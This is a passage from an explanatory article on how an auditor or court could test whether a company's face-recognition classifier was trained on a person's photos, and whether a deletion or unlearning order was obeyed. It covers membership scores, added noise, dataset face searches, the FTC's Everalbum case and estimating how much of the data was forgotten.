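Controlling where the photos come from is simpler. The auditor could download them directly from Ana's social network, or use a dated backup that neither side has touched. The auditor should also record a digital fingerprint of each file before testing, so that the company's expert can check that the files are the same. For marked photos, the sealed record serves this purpose.

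Developers can make an audit less sensitive by adding noise to the probabilities their model returns. They may have an honest reason to do this, since the noise can also help keep strangers from learning who is in the training set. Gao and colleagues mention MemGuard, an earlier defence of this type.

Suppose the company adds random noise to its classifier's output, and the noise in each score is as large as the natural variation. The auditor averages the scores of Ana's 20 photos:

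| | Members detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 16% | 1% |
| Noise, threshold set on the noisy service | 8% | 1% |
| Noise, threshold set without noise | 24% | 5% |

In the case shown in the last row, an auditor who sets the threshold with noise-free reference models would accuse an innocent company five times as often as intended. The auditor should therefore send the comparison photos through the same service as Ana's, in random order and at about the same time.

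If the service adds fresh noise to every answer, the auditor can submit each photo many times and average the answers. This doesn't work if the service always adds the same noise to the same photo. A dishonest company could also give the auditor's account different answers from those it gives everyone else, or replace the model once it hears about the complaint. Ana's auditor should save the classifier's answers before contacting the company, and repeat some queries from an ordinary customer's account.

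A positive result is less convincing if the photos were altered, as is a negative result if the model's answers were. A court would have more reason to trust an audit if both sides had agreed on the photos and the procedure beforehand and an independent expert had run the model on a computer that neither side controlled.

### Looking at the records instead

If a court can order access to the model, it may also be able to order the company to produce its records, which often show more directly whether Ana's photos were used. Many datasets come with a list of web addresses, so finding her photos may only require searching that list for her profile. Download logs and supplier contracts can also show when and where the company got the photos, which a membership score can't.

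Records can be useful even if they don't name anyone. Suppose they show that the company trained on a random 10% of the public photos on Ana's social network. If it picked each photo independently, there is an 88% chance that it used at least one of Ana's 20. If it used only 1%, the chance is 18%. For someone with a single photo, the chances would be 10% and 1%.

Evidence about how a system handles everyone's photos suits class actions, because it doesn't have to be gathered again for each person. In June 2026, a judge certified three classes of iPhone users who say that a face recognition feature in Apple's Photos app collected their biometric data without consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026).

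If the company hands over the dataset, the auditor can search it for Ana's face, but this method, too, can produce a false match. To keep the chance of one at 0.1% across a million strangers' photos, the search program could wrongly match only about one pair of photos in a billion.

Picking a similarity threshold by eye is risky. The people who built WebFace42M, a training set of about two million people, tried to remove everyone who also appeared in the IJB-C test, treating a cosine similarity above 0.7 as a match. When Dai and colleagues searched the training set with a different face recognition model in November 2026, 148 people from IJB-C still had a match above 0.7. The researchers flagged 510 with their own threshold, which they had set using people known to be absent from the training set. Allowing for the flags that reviewers couldn't confirm, they estimate that about 10% of the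 people in IJB-C were still in the training set.

A fixed threshold like 0.7 produces more false matches in some searches than in others. The best match for someone who isn't in the collection tends to be closer when the collection is larger, and also depends on the model and the quality of the photos. The auditor should therefore set a new threshold for each search using people who aren't in the collection, with about as many photos of each as Ana has. Dai and colleagues also warn against searching with a model trained on the same collection, because the model would tend to give high scores to the people in it.

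A face search still has a big advantage over a membership test because it produces a photo that people can look at. Ana may recognise her own kitchen in the photo or remember the day it was taken, but nobody can check a membership score of 2.9 that way.

The main weakness of disclosed data is that the company might leave something out. A membership audit could again be useful for detecting such an omission. With the disclosed dataset and the company's training settings, the auditor largely avoids guessing at the company's data and can train reference models that closely resemble the company's model but were not trained on Ana's photos. If the company's classifier responds to her photos very differently from all the reference models, the disclosed dataset may be incomplete.

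### Checking that a company has deleted the photos

Winning a case may lead to an order to delete the data, and someone then has to check that the company obeyed. One example is the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC said that the company had misled some users about when it would apply face recognition to their photos, used faces from users' photos to develop its face recognition technology, and kept deactivated users' photos despite promising to delete them.

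The FTC's order, which became final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The case didn't depend on a membership test. The FTC's complaint describes how the company built its training datasets, the kind of detail investigators get from records.

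An order to delete a whole model is fairly easy to check if the model is available to the public. An auditor who saved the model's responses to a few thousand photos can submit the same photos to its replacement. If both models return identical probabilities for every photo, the company is almost certainly still using the old model. It is harder to tell whether the company built the new model by adjusting the old one.

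Sometimes the company keeps its model and tries to remove only the effect of certain photos, which is called machine unlearning. Suppose Ana's auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has removed the effect of her 20 photos, and the test then comes out negative. If the photos still had their full effect, the test would have been negative 84% of the time anyway, so the result raises the chance that the company removed it to only 54%.

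A regulator could do much better by testing everyone's deleted photos together. With 1,000 photos from different people, a trace of 0.3 standard deviations in each would move the average by 9.5 standard errors if the errors were independent. A negative result would then be good evidence that most of the trace was gone, provided the comparison photos were similar.

An ordinary membership test can also miss the trace a photo leaves after unlearning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that a photo the model has "unlearned" isn't the same as one it never saw. Unlearning often works by pushing the model in the opposite direction from training, and it can push too far. For example, reference models gave photo 9 an average score of 1.0 when trained without it and 3.0 when trained with it. If the company's model gives the photo a score of −2.0 after unlearning, the test will classify it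 as a non-member. But this score is 3 standard deviations below what a model that never saw the photo would typically give, so the photo has still left a trace.

Sun and colleagues instead treat the deleted photos as a mixture of members and non-members, much as Łapacz and colleagues did to estimate how much of a dataset a developer had used. They use features that the model computes to estimate the non-member share, ρ, which runs from 0 for no forgetting to 1 for complete forgetting. For example, if one feature averages 3.0 for members, 1.0 for non-members and 1.4 for the deleted photos, ρ is (3.0 − 1.4)/(3.0 − 1.0), or 0.8. The actual method uses many features and compares their averages, how much they vary and how they vary together. It repeats the calculation on random resamples of the deleted photos to give a range for ρ.

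The method needs no reference models, and it did better than the membership tests Sun and colleagues compared it with. But it requires photos known to be in the training set, which in practice means the company has to help. It is also unreliable with few photos, so it would suit a regulator checking thousands of deletions better than Ana checking 20. Finally, it treats the deleted photos as a mixture of members and non-members, which does not describe them well if unlearning has made them unlike both.

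This method gives an estimate, whereas Ensembled Membership Auditing starts by assuming that the model still retains the data and then gives a yes-or-no answer. Neither method can show that the company deleted Ana's photo files, because the company could remove every trace of them from the model and keep the originals on a server.

A positive result after deletion can mislead too, because near-copies can trigger a flag, as Liu and colleagues showed. If the company deleted photo 9 and retrained its classifier but kept the brightened copy that Ana's friend had posted, the test might still flag photo 9. Whether the company disobeyed the deletion order would then depend on the order's wording. An order to delete every photo of Ana would cover the friend's copy, but an order to delete particular files may not.
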